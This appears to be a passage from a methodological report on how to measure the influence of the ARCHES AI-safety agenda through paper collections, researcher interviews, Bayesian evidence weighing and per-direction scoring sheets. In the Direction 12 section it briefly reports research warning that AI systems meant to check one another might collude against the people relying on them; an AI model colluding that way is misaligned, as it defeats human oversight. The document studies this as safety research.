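Their database search required a form of "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could miss papers on explainability or committees that use none of these words. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. One of these, unsafe exploration, could serve as a comparison topic, but none is specifically about interactions between AI systems, the subject of 12 ARCHES directions. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where some of the quickest responses to ARCHES would have appeared.

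In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, assembled a much larger public collection of 1,780 papers on AI safety, including preprints, and 1,775 on AI ethics, up to July 2025. Each paper has up to three labels for the risks or remedies it deals with, so a paper on two topics can count towards both. A scorer would still have to sort the papers again by ARCHES direction.

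The sampling could show growth that never happened. The ethics papers come from two conferences that began in 2018, which leaves only two years before ARCHES for comparison. Many of the safety papers come from a list of 35 prominent laboratories and researchers. Any laboratory founded after 2020 has no earlier papers, so all its papers count as growth. A scorer could reduce this problem by counting only groups that were publishing before 2020.

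The collection may be more useful for finding traces of ARCHES than for measuring growth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh obtained the full text of all but 19 of its papers. Anyone who did the same could search about 3,500 papers for citations of ARCHES and for the word "prepotent", then see whether the share citing ARCHES rose or fell as each topic grew.

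## How to interview researchers about influence

Counts of papers can't show why a team chose its project, but team members may remember. An interviewer can ask them how the project began, whether they had read ARCHES by then, and what they would have done without it. None of the surveys discussed below is about ARCHES, so a scorer should look for a published study that is before starting interviews.

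### Whom to interview

| Group | Whom to invite | Interviews to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who cite ARCHES | All of them, since there are only a few dozen | As many as agree |
| Authors who work on a direction without citing ARCHES | A random sample from papers on two or three directions | 12 |
| Funders and programme leads | People who have run grants or fellowships on the directions' topics since 2020 | 6 |
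| The ARCHES authors | Critch and Krueger, separately | 2 |

Funders matter because they can pass on an idea without its source. Suppose a programme officer reads Direction 14 and then offers grants for work on readable machine communication. The applicants may truthfully say they have never heard of ARCHES, even though their projects would exist because of it.

Interviewing 12 authors who don't cite ARCHES can show that some took up a direction because of it, but 12 is too few to estimate how common this is. Even if 22% of all such non-citing authors had done so, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

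The number of interviews will depend heavily on how the scorer approaches people. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 AI researchers to rate research areas and got answers from 53. In 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (Open Phil) surveyed people working on, or interested in, long-term risks, and 217 of the 242 people it invited responded, although the questions took most of them two or three hours. Where possible, someone the recipient knew sent the invitation, which offered $200. If 44 authors cite ARCHES, the first response rate would produce four or five interviews and the second about 40. A scorer without Open Phil's connections should expect something in between and pay people for their time.

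### The order of the questions

The invitation should say that the study is about how AI research projects begin, without mentioning ARCHES. Researchers who know the study is about ARCHES will search their memories for it. The interviewer can explain this at the end and let the researchers correct or withdraw their answers.

Open Phil's survey shows how much prompting matters. Open Phil first asked people to describe, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do. It later showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and asked how each had affected them. Open Phil itself ranked first or second on the measures based on the list, but 13th or 15th on those based on free answers.

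Part of that gap may be flattery, since respondents knew who was asking. Some may also have credited Open Phil for funding other items on the list. But a list can remind people of real influences they had forgotten, so it makes sense to ask for an unprompted account first and then show the list.

| Stage | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Unprompted history | "How did this project begin? What were you working on just before it?" |
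| Unprompted sources | "Which people, papers, talks or events affected your choice of question or method? Please include any from outside AI safety." |
| List of agendas | "Which of these had you read, even in part, when the project began? Did any of them affect what you decided to do?" |
| ARCHES | "How did you first hear of ARCHES, and which parts have you read? What in your project came from it, if anything?" |
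| Without ARCHES | "If nobody had written ARCHES, what would you have worked on? What would be different in the paper?" |
| Records | "Do you have a draft, email or grant application from that time that you could show me?" |

Interviewers should ask funders slightly different questions, such as "How did this topic get into your call for proposals?" They should ask Critch and Krueger what they hoped readers would do, and which readers told them at the time about changing their plans because of ARCHES. The people they name are good leads for further interviews.

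The list of agendas should include ARCHES, several other agendas such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a decoy. The decoy idea comes from a survey of inventors by Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*. They asked each inventor about three earlier patents and said the inventor had cited all of them, but one was a placebo, a similar patent that the inventor hadn't cited. Over 80% of respondents gave the placebo the lowest score for familiarity, while 28% reported high familiarity with the patents they had cited.

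For ARCHES, the best decoy is a real agenda that came out after the project began. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) would do for a project from 2021. Anyone who says it affected the decision to start must be mistaken, and the share of people who make this mistake gives a rough correction for the answers about ARCHES. Let *r* be the share who say that ARCHES affected their decision, and *f* the share who say this of the decoy. If everyone whom ARCHES influenced says so, and the others make false reports at the rate *f*, the true share is

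*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose 9 of 30 people credit ARCHES and 3 credit the decoy. The estimated share influenced by ARCHES is then *p* = (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.22, which is six or seven people rather than nine. With so few interviews, this estimate is rough, and the method works best if the decoy is about as well known as ARCHES.

The questions must also distinguish actual influence from possible influence. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 lead authors, covering 207 computer science papers, to pick out earlier papers that "did or could have" advanced their projects, including papers they hadn't come across at the time. When the question was about a particular subfield, 44% of the papers they picked were missing from their own reference lists. Some of these may have influenced the work without being cited, and others may have been papers the researchers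 first saw during the study.

That wording suits *ScholarCatalyst*, which tests whether software can find useful papers. In an ARCHES study, it would put a researcher who followed Direction 14 in the same category as one who wished they had heard of it. Kim and colleagues also saved time by giving the authors drafts written by a language model to revise. An interviewer shouldn't do this, because a plausible draft could easily replace a vague memory.

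### Coding the answers

Two people should code the transcripts separately, as with the citing passages. They should record when ARCHES first came up and what the interviewee said about it.

| Invented answer | Code |
|---|---|
| "I was looking for a thesis topic, read Direction 22 and dropped my other idea." (unprompted) | Direction-level uptake, unprompted |
| "Now that I see it on the list, we added the second experiment because of Direction 14." | Direction-level uptake, prompted |
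| "I took the term 'multi/multi' from it for the introduction." | Framing influence |
| "I read it after we had finished the experiments. Nothing would have changed." | Independent convergence |
| "David Krueger suggested the problem to me. I never read the report." | Unresolved; ask Krueger where the suggestion came from |
| "I honestly can't remember." | No evidence either way |

Answers like the one about Krueger may be common. In open-ended answers to Open Phil's survey, respondents gave specific people about twice as much credit as books, blog posts and other written works. A conversation with an ARCHES author counts towards the report's influence only if the idea came from the report.

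Some researchers will say that without ARCHES they would have done the same project a year or two later. This still counts as uptake, because ARCHES changed when the work began. The coder should record how much earlier it began, because bringing a project forward by a year is a smaller effect than causing one that would never have happened otherwise.

### What surveys of authors have found

The most useful evidence on this kind of testimony comes from *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022). In early 2018 the team emailed 63,049 corresponding authors on papers published in 2015, and 15% of them reached the end of the survey. The team got usable answers from 9,380 people about 17,154 references.

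The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" The five possible answers ran from "very minor" to "very major". A minor influence affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence in the discussion. A major influence affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, and a very major one motivated the whole project. About 54% of the references had a minor influence or less, and only 17.6% had a major or very major one.

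Teplitskiy and colleagues found that highly cited works had more influence per citation. They estimated that a reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of at least a major influence on the paper citing it, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations. ARCHES's citation count is between those two, so if 44 papers cite it, we might expect it to have had a major influence on three to seven of them. However, the survey's 15 fields did not include computer science.

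*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* tested whether people exaggerate the influence of famous work. It showed a random 15% of respondents how often each reference had been cited. If people felt they ought to credit famous papers, this reminder should have made them do so more, but it had no measurable effect on the influence they reported. As another precaution, described in the supplement, the survey reversed the order of the answer options for some respondents, chosen at random.

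That result is reassuring, but few of those respondents can have had much at stake. A researcher who hopes to work with Krueger has more reason to be generous. Teplitskiy and colleagues also left out self-citations, because people rate their own papers much more favourably than other people's. For the same reason, a scorer should report Critch and Krueger's answers separately from everyone else's.

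Interviews and citation coding may also give different answers about the same paper. Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, asked corresponding authors which works had shaped or inspired their papers, and received answers about 2,295 papers. Each author could choose from up to eight of the paper's references and could also name other works. The researchers then used software to check whether the text around each citation described building on the work's ideas, framing or methods. The text did so for only 7.6% of the named works for which it was available.

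The authors may have been too generous, the software may have missed some cases, or researchers may not say in print what inspired them. If researchers often leave this out, those who mention ARCHES only in general terms are as worth interviewing as those whose papers discuss a specific research direction.

### Recall errors, politeness and the wish to appear original

ARCHES is more than six years old, so people's memories of how a project began will often have faded. Jaffe and colleagues found that inventors were more likely to report knowing of the placebo patent, or having had contact with its inventor, when that patent was older. People can also contradict themselves within one sitting. In a sample of 50 respondents to Open Phil's survey, about 20% named an organisation, work or meeting place among the most important factors in their lives, but later ranked a different one higher.

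As with Cooperative AI, dated drafts are the best check on memory. A shared document's version history may show in minutes when an idea first appeared. *Measuring academic influence* (2015), the study by Zhu and colleagues that classed about a tenth of references as influential, relied on authors to identify their own key references. It suggests another check, asking the same people again after a long delay. If their answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though matching answers could also be wrong.

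Politeness could make ARCHES look more influential than it was. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 26% of participants said they would cite authors to stay on good terms with people in their field. Interviewees might exaggerate its influence for the same reason. The interviewer should have no close connection to Critch or Krueger, and should promise not to reveal who said what.

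Old emails can help, but it matters who received them. A researcher who thanked Critch for an inspiring report may only have been polite. If the researcher wrote "let's try the penalty in Direction 14" to a co-author, that is much better evidence, because they had no reason to flatter anyone.

Researchers may also understate an influence because they want to appear original. They may prefer to remember an idea as their own, especially if it made their reputation, and Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment with citation counts wasn't designed to detect this. It may help to ask what a researcher was reading the month they had the idea before asking where it came from, since listing what they read doesn't sound like an admission. The interviewer can also talk to co-authors separately.

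Funders reward originality, so a grant application that doesn't mention ARCHES is weak evidence that the applicant didn't draw on it. Applicants may be more candid in their early notes and drafts.

People may also claim to have read more than they have. Simkin's *Read before you cite!* estimates, from misprints copied between reference lists, that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read the original. It suggests asking scientists "Do you read all of the papers that you cite?" as a test of honesty. Someone who says yes may be unusually diligent, but the interviewer should check their other answers more carefully.

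### Critch's podcast interview

Critch explained why he wrote ARCHES in a September 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in a chapter that starts at 2:53 and lasts about four minutes. He recorded the interview within months of the report's release, before there was much of a reception to explain or defend.

The recording is therefore a good way to check what Critch says now about his intentions. If he tells an interviewer that he mainly wanted people to work on modelling committees, the scorer can listen to those four minutes and see whether he said anything similar in 2020. According to the show notes, he thought the most likely source of existential risk was the combined side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders, so we might expect him to have hoped for more work on that.

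The recording is still an author's account, given after publication in an interview meant to interest people in the report. Krueger, who disagreed with Critch about priorities, wasn't on the programme. The recording also can't show whether any listener later read ARCHES or changed their research because of it. One listener did take up some of its terms, but we know this only from an essay that person published about them in October 2020.

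### Asking what matters now

Asking experts which of the 29 directions are important would measure something other than the agenda's success, as the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues shows. Respondents rated areas of research on AI reliability and security, from a list of 105, by how far they agreed with two statements: that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas.

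All six areas concerned with interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30, with multi-agent security eighth and safety in multi-agent interactions 11th. The published list gives Critch, Dennis and Russell's 2022 paper on game theory as an example of work on safety in multi-agent interactions. O'Brien and colleagues also thank Krueger. Someone looking for the influence of ARCHES could easily get excited about this.

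But the respondents didn't see the example papers, and the bibliography doesn't include ARCHES. Only six or seven people rated each of those two areas. More importantly, the ratings don't show why anyone held their opinion. Respondents could have become worried about groups of AI systems because companies were starting to build them.

A low rating wouldn't rule out influence either. Formal verification, the topic of Direction 3, came 54th. A respondent could have started working on it in 2020 because of ARCHES, and concluded by 2025 that $10 million wouldn't achieve much. The survey was anonymous, so a scorer can't ask respondents whether this happened.

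The survey is more useful for finding people to interview. O'Brien and colleagues list example papers for each area, and they invited each paper's first author to take part. A scorer could use the same list, plus a random sample of lesser-known papers, to find researchers who work on a direction's topic without citing ARCHES.

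## How to score one direction from all the evidence

A scorer who has coded the citing passages, traced the authors, compared dates and interviewed some researchers will have conflicting evidence about a direction. A single mark out of ten would hide the conflict, so it is better to fill in a sheet with four separate entries.

### The scoring sheet

| Entry | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
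| **Technical progress** | How far has research come towards what the text under the direction asks for? | None, little, moderate, substantial |
| **Contribution of ARCHES** | What is the best evidence that someone began or changed work because of the direction? | Documented, probable, only compatible, none found, cannot be determined |
| **Independent convergence** | How good is the evidence that the work would have happened without ARCHES? | Weak, moderate, strong, cannot be determined |
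| **Confidence** | How likely are the other three entries to survive further checking? | Low, medium or high for each, with a reason |

"Documented", "probable" and "only compatible" have the same meanings as in author tracing.

The scorer records framing influence once for the whole report, on its own line. Prepotence and the delegation taxonomy don't belong to any one direction, so entering their influence on every direction's sheet would count it 29 times.

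Turning the answers into numbers and adding them up can hide how much effect ARCHES had. Suppose each of the first three entries can score from 0 to 3. One direction gets 3 for progress, 0 for contribution and 3 for convergence, while another gets 3, 3 and 0. Both total 6, although ARCHES had no visible effect on the first and a large effect on the second. Subtracting convergence from contribution wouldn't help, because 50 independent papers don't cancel out three that began because of ARCHES. Confidence doesn't belong in the total either, because it isn't an amount of success.

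"None found" and "cannot be determined" are easy to confuse. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that at least one team took up a direction because of ARCHES. If a search that would find such a team 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance drops to about 5%, and "none found" is a fair entry. If the search would find such a team only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 18%, so the scorer should enter "cannot be determined" and note what evidence would settle the question. The same entry is right when the drafts are lost and the only person who knew how the project began can't remember.

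A scorer reporting on all 29 directions should keep "cannot be determined" separate from low scores and not convert it to zero. If five directions had documented uptake, four had no uptake and 20 were undetermined, the number with uptake could be anywhere from 5 to 25.

### Critch's ratings of research areas

There is a precedent for using separate scales. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives ten areas of AI research scores out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much contributions to the area would improve existential safety, allowing for people who would use them for other purposes. Educational value is how much a researcher concerned with existential safety would learn from the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary, which he estimated for 2015, 2020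 and 2030.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Agent foundations is theoretical work, including game theory, on what agents are and how they decide. Out-of-distribution robustness means a system stays reliable when conditions differ from those in its training.

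Critch distinguished adequate technical progress from attention, which he called "buzz". Under his definition, a popular topic can still be neglected, though he noted that buzz may lead to progress later by drawing people in. The progress entry on the scoring sheet should likewise exclude buzz. A hundred essays calling for explainable AI would show that people care about Direction 1, but they wouldn't make any AI system easier to understand.

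He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made them with essentially no deference to other researchers. He also rated existing areas rather than the 29 directions, so a scorer can't copy his 8 for interpretability onto the sheet for Direction 1.

Critch gave agent foundations a 3 for helpfulness even though he thought targeted work on real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, because the same understanding could also be used to build forces that harm society. The score alone makes the area look useless. Raemon, who reviewed the post on the forum, was surprised to learn Critch's reasoning and pointed out that the table didn't separate unhelpful fields from those that both help and harm. Each entry on a scoring sheet should therefore come with a sentence or two of explanation.

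Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the most substantial objection in the comments. Critch had given robustness a helpfulness score of only 1 because he expected progress on it mainly to help companies deploy AI sooner. Christiano replied that this seemed to assume companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. He thought they were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

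Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Before the research, it would have released one with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed. If better methods raise reliability to 8, it can release one with a speed of 2, and the public gets a slower but more reliable system.

Critch answered that he did more or less assume a fixed level of reliability. He believed reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. On that assumption, robustness research would bring the release date forward without making the released system much more reliable.

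Critch and Christiano could agree on how far robustness research had come and still disagree about whether it had made anyone safer. Reading robustness papers won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how companies behave, so the scoring sheet has no entry for helpfulness.

### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

To fill in the contribution entry, a scorer has to weigh very different clues, such as a line in the acknowledgements and an answer in an interview. Bayes' rule provides a consistent way to do this. In odds form, it is

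posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how plausible an explanation is compared with a rival before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds measure this afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the rival is true.

People often forget to test rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, looked at 56 articles on environmental politics and found that only ten made some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence. A story about ARCHES can fit all the evidence and still be wrong, because a rival story may fit it better.

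A hypothetical paper describes robots that send each other readable messages. The team may have started the project because of Direction 14, or because its robots had become too hard to debug. We assume prior odds of 1 to 9 that ARCHES was responsible, which is a 10% chance.

The acknowledgements credit ARCHES as an inspiration. A team that began because of Direction 14 might write this 40% of the time, and a team that began because of a debugging problem might write it 5% of the time, to be polite. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

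The scorer then interviews a member of the team who had no part in writing the acknowledgements. This person says that the team chose its question after reading Direction 14. If we would expect that answer 60% of the time under the ARCHES explanation and 15% under the rival, the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are

(1/9) × 8 × 4 = 32/9

or about 3.6 to 1, which is a 78% chance that ARCHES was responsible.

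The result depends heavily on the prior. Starting odds of 1 to 99 would give 24%, and even odds would give 97%. Fairfield and Charman recommend letting readers supply their own priors, so a scorer should publish the ratios of 8 and 4 as well as the 78%. They also accept that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is always somewhat arbitrary, and suggest giving a range when a judgement is especially hard. If the ratio for the interview could be anything from 2 to 6, the chance is between 64% and 84%.

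### Two statements from one person

Now suppose the interviewee also wrote the acknowledgements. Someone who has already credited ARCHES in print will probably do so again in an interview, whether or not ARCHES was responsible. We might expect this 90% of the time if it was and 75% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio for the interview then falls from 4 to 1.2, and the posterior odds are about 1.07 to 1, a probability of 52%. Keeping the ratio at 4 would count one person's testimony twice.

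The general rule, which Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, explain in detail, is to judge each new piece of evidence in the light of the evidence already counted:

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and *H*)

Here *H* is the explanation, *E*₁ the acknowledgement and *E*₂ the interview. Two people don't always provide independent evidence either. In one of their examples, an informant who tells the same story as a newspaper article may have learned it from that article. Similarly, two co-authors may have agreed years ago on an account of how their project began.

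Fairfield and Charman also advise that, when weighing testimony, we take as given only that a particular person made the claim, not that the claim is true. They imagine a president's adviser who says that Congress accepted a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. The adviser might well say this even if the real reason was bribery. Similarly, a researcher might well praise ARCHES even if the praise is undeserved.

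### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Sometimes one fact is strong enough to make the arithmetic unnecessary. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes several tests used in process tracing, a method of explaining individual cases from detailed clues. The most useful here are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing doesn't prove it. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, uses timing as an example, since a cause must come before its effect. The claim that the published ARCHES started the Cooperative AI agenda fails this test, because Dafoe and his co-authors had a draft in August 2019, before ARCHES was published. The claim that ARCHES influenced an explainability paper begun in 2023 passes, but so would the same claim about thousands of other papers that owe nothing to ARCHES.

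A smoking gun, such as an email in which one co-author suggests Direction 14's penalty to another, confirms an explanation. Its absence weakens the explanation only somewhat, because most teams that ARCHES influenced probably never wrote such an email or no longer have it.

Fairfield and Charman dislike these categories because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They criticise a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the evidence was 20% likely if the hypothesis was true and 5% likely if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so this evidence is no stronger than the invented interview. They would reserve "decisive" for a ratio of around 1,000. Collier had warned against applying the categories too rigidly, and in 2019 he added a note recommending Bayesian tools alongside them. A sensible compromise is to use hoop tests to discard impossible claims quickly, then estimate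 likelihood ratios for the rest.

### The sheet for Direction 1

Critch and Krueger wanted Direction 1, transparency and explainability, to help the people responsible for a powerful AI system understand it well enough before release to establish that it wasn't misaligned and prepotent.

Researchers have made substantial progress on the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability and its uses in safety. It describes studies that found the parts of a language model responsible for particular tasks, such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Sparse autoencoders separate a network's activity into features that people can often interpret, and by mid-2024 researchers could apply them to models with billions of parameters.

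Progress towards the purpose has been much slower. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They are unsure whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. Critch and Krueger had given a similar warning in their section on side effects, that interpretability tools might help engineers build more complex systems and then fail on the nearly prepotent ones.

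The evidence for independent convergence is strong. Interpretability research was active well before 2020, and Critch expected it to become far less neglected by 2030 because companies would need it to develop their products faster.

The contribution of ARCHES is harder to score. The agenda can't have caused most of the field's growth, but it may have influenced a few papers. Until someone searches the technical papers for signs of influence, such as the unusual proposal to supplement human ratings with a dialogue program, the right entry is "cannot be determined".

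### The sheet for Direction 12

Direction 12 concerns decision-makers that can see each other's inner workings. In 2020, nearly all the relevant work was theoretical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has since added experiments in which language models wrote programs to play against each other, and each program could read its opponent's code. Some programs analysed that code and adapted their strategy to it.

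The theory has also advanced. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) settled an open problem about what happens when DUPOC meets its counterpart, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Its proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

They then ran Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with partial transparency, in which a program receives only probabilities for which program its opponent might be. Greater transparency increased both the cooperation that was stable once established and the cooperation that emerged as successful strategies spread through a population.

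Duclaux and colleagues see this as a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them. One use that Critch and Krueger had in mind is similar, with one AI system overseeing others and able to read their source code. But the players in both new papers are programs. Neither paper studies the case Critch and Krueger wanted to start with, one person and one fairly transparent AI system, so progress on the direction is only moderate.

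The best candidate for uptake is still Critch, Dennis and Russell's 2022 paper, though its link to Direction 12 is compatible with influence but doesn't establish it. Duclaux and colleagues build on that paper, but also had other sources for studying partial transparency, including a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues in which programs see only how similar they are to their opponents.

The evidence for convergence is moderate. Critch was publishing on open-source game theory before ARCHES, so he might well have continued without it. But he expected agent foundations to remain badly neglected, so we have less reason than with interpretability to think the field would have grown without encouragement.

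| Entry | Direction 1 | Direction 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical progress** | Substantial on tools, little on showing that a powerful system is safe | Moderate between programs, little between people and AI |
| **Contribution of ARCHES** | Cannot be determined | Only compatible |
| **Independent convergence** | Strong | Moderate |
| **Confidence** | High for progress and convergence; low for contribution, because a proper search is missing | Medium for progress and convergence; low for contribution, because one dated draft could change it |

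Framing influence would have its own line, marked "documented, extent unknown". The October 2020 essay describes how ARCHES changed its writer's mind, and Carlsmith used the taxonomy, but a few cases can't show how common such influence is.

### What a citation count would have suggested

We can't use the unverified total of 44 citations to distinguish the two directions. Researchers have made real progress on each, but both get zero in the coded sample, so someone might wrongly conclude that both had failed.

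Counting citations to later papers on the two topics would cause the opposite mistake. Interpretability (Direction 1) is a far larger field than open-source game theory (Direction 12), so Direction 1 would look like the great success of ARCHES. But the field's size is a reason to doubt that ARCHES made much difference to it. The sheets show where to look next, though they don't establish that ARCHES did more for Direction 12. The scorer should ask Critch, Dennis and Russell for early drafts for Direction 12, while for Direction 1 it would be better to search many papers for unusual ideas from ARCHES.

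### A version for one week

Someone with a single week should score one direction, preferably a narrow one such as Direction 14 or Direction 22.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | List what the text under the direction asks for. Email five researchers on the topic to ask how their projects began, without mentioning ARCHES. |
| 2 and 3 | Merge the citation lists from several indexes and code every passage that cites ARCHES. |
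| 4 | Read ten papers on the topic. Check their acknowledgements, their reference lists and any evidence of when the work began. |
| 5 | Ask the researchers who replied whether they had read ARCHES by then and whether they have early drafts. Fill in the sheet and the line for framing influence. |

This leaves out the second coder, so you can't calculate kappa or tell how much the results depend on one person's judgement. It also leaves out the comparison with similar topics, so the convergence entry is little more than an informed guess. Five emails may bring only one or two replies, and those are more likely to come from people with something nice to say about ARCHES.

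The biggest compromise is in the search for people who took up the direction without citing ARCHES. If ARCHES influenced 5% of the papers on a topic, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. If the scorer happens to find evidence such as a dated draft that quotes the direction, that could still justify "documented". Otherwise, the scorer will usually have to enter "cannot be determined" for the contribution of ARCHES.
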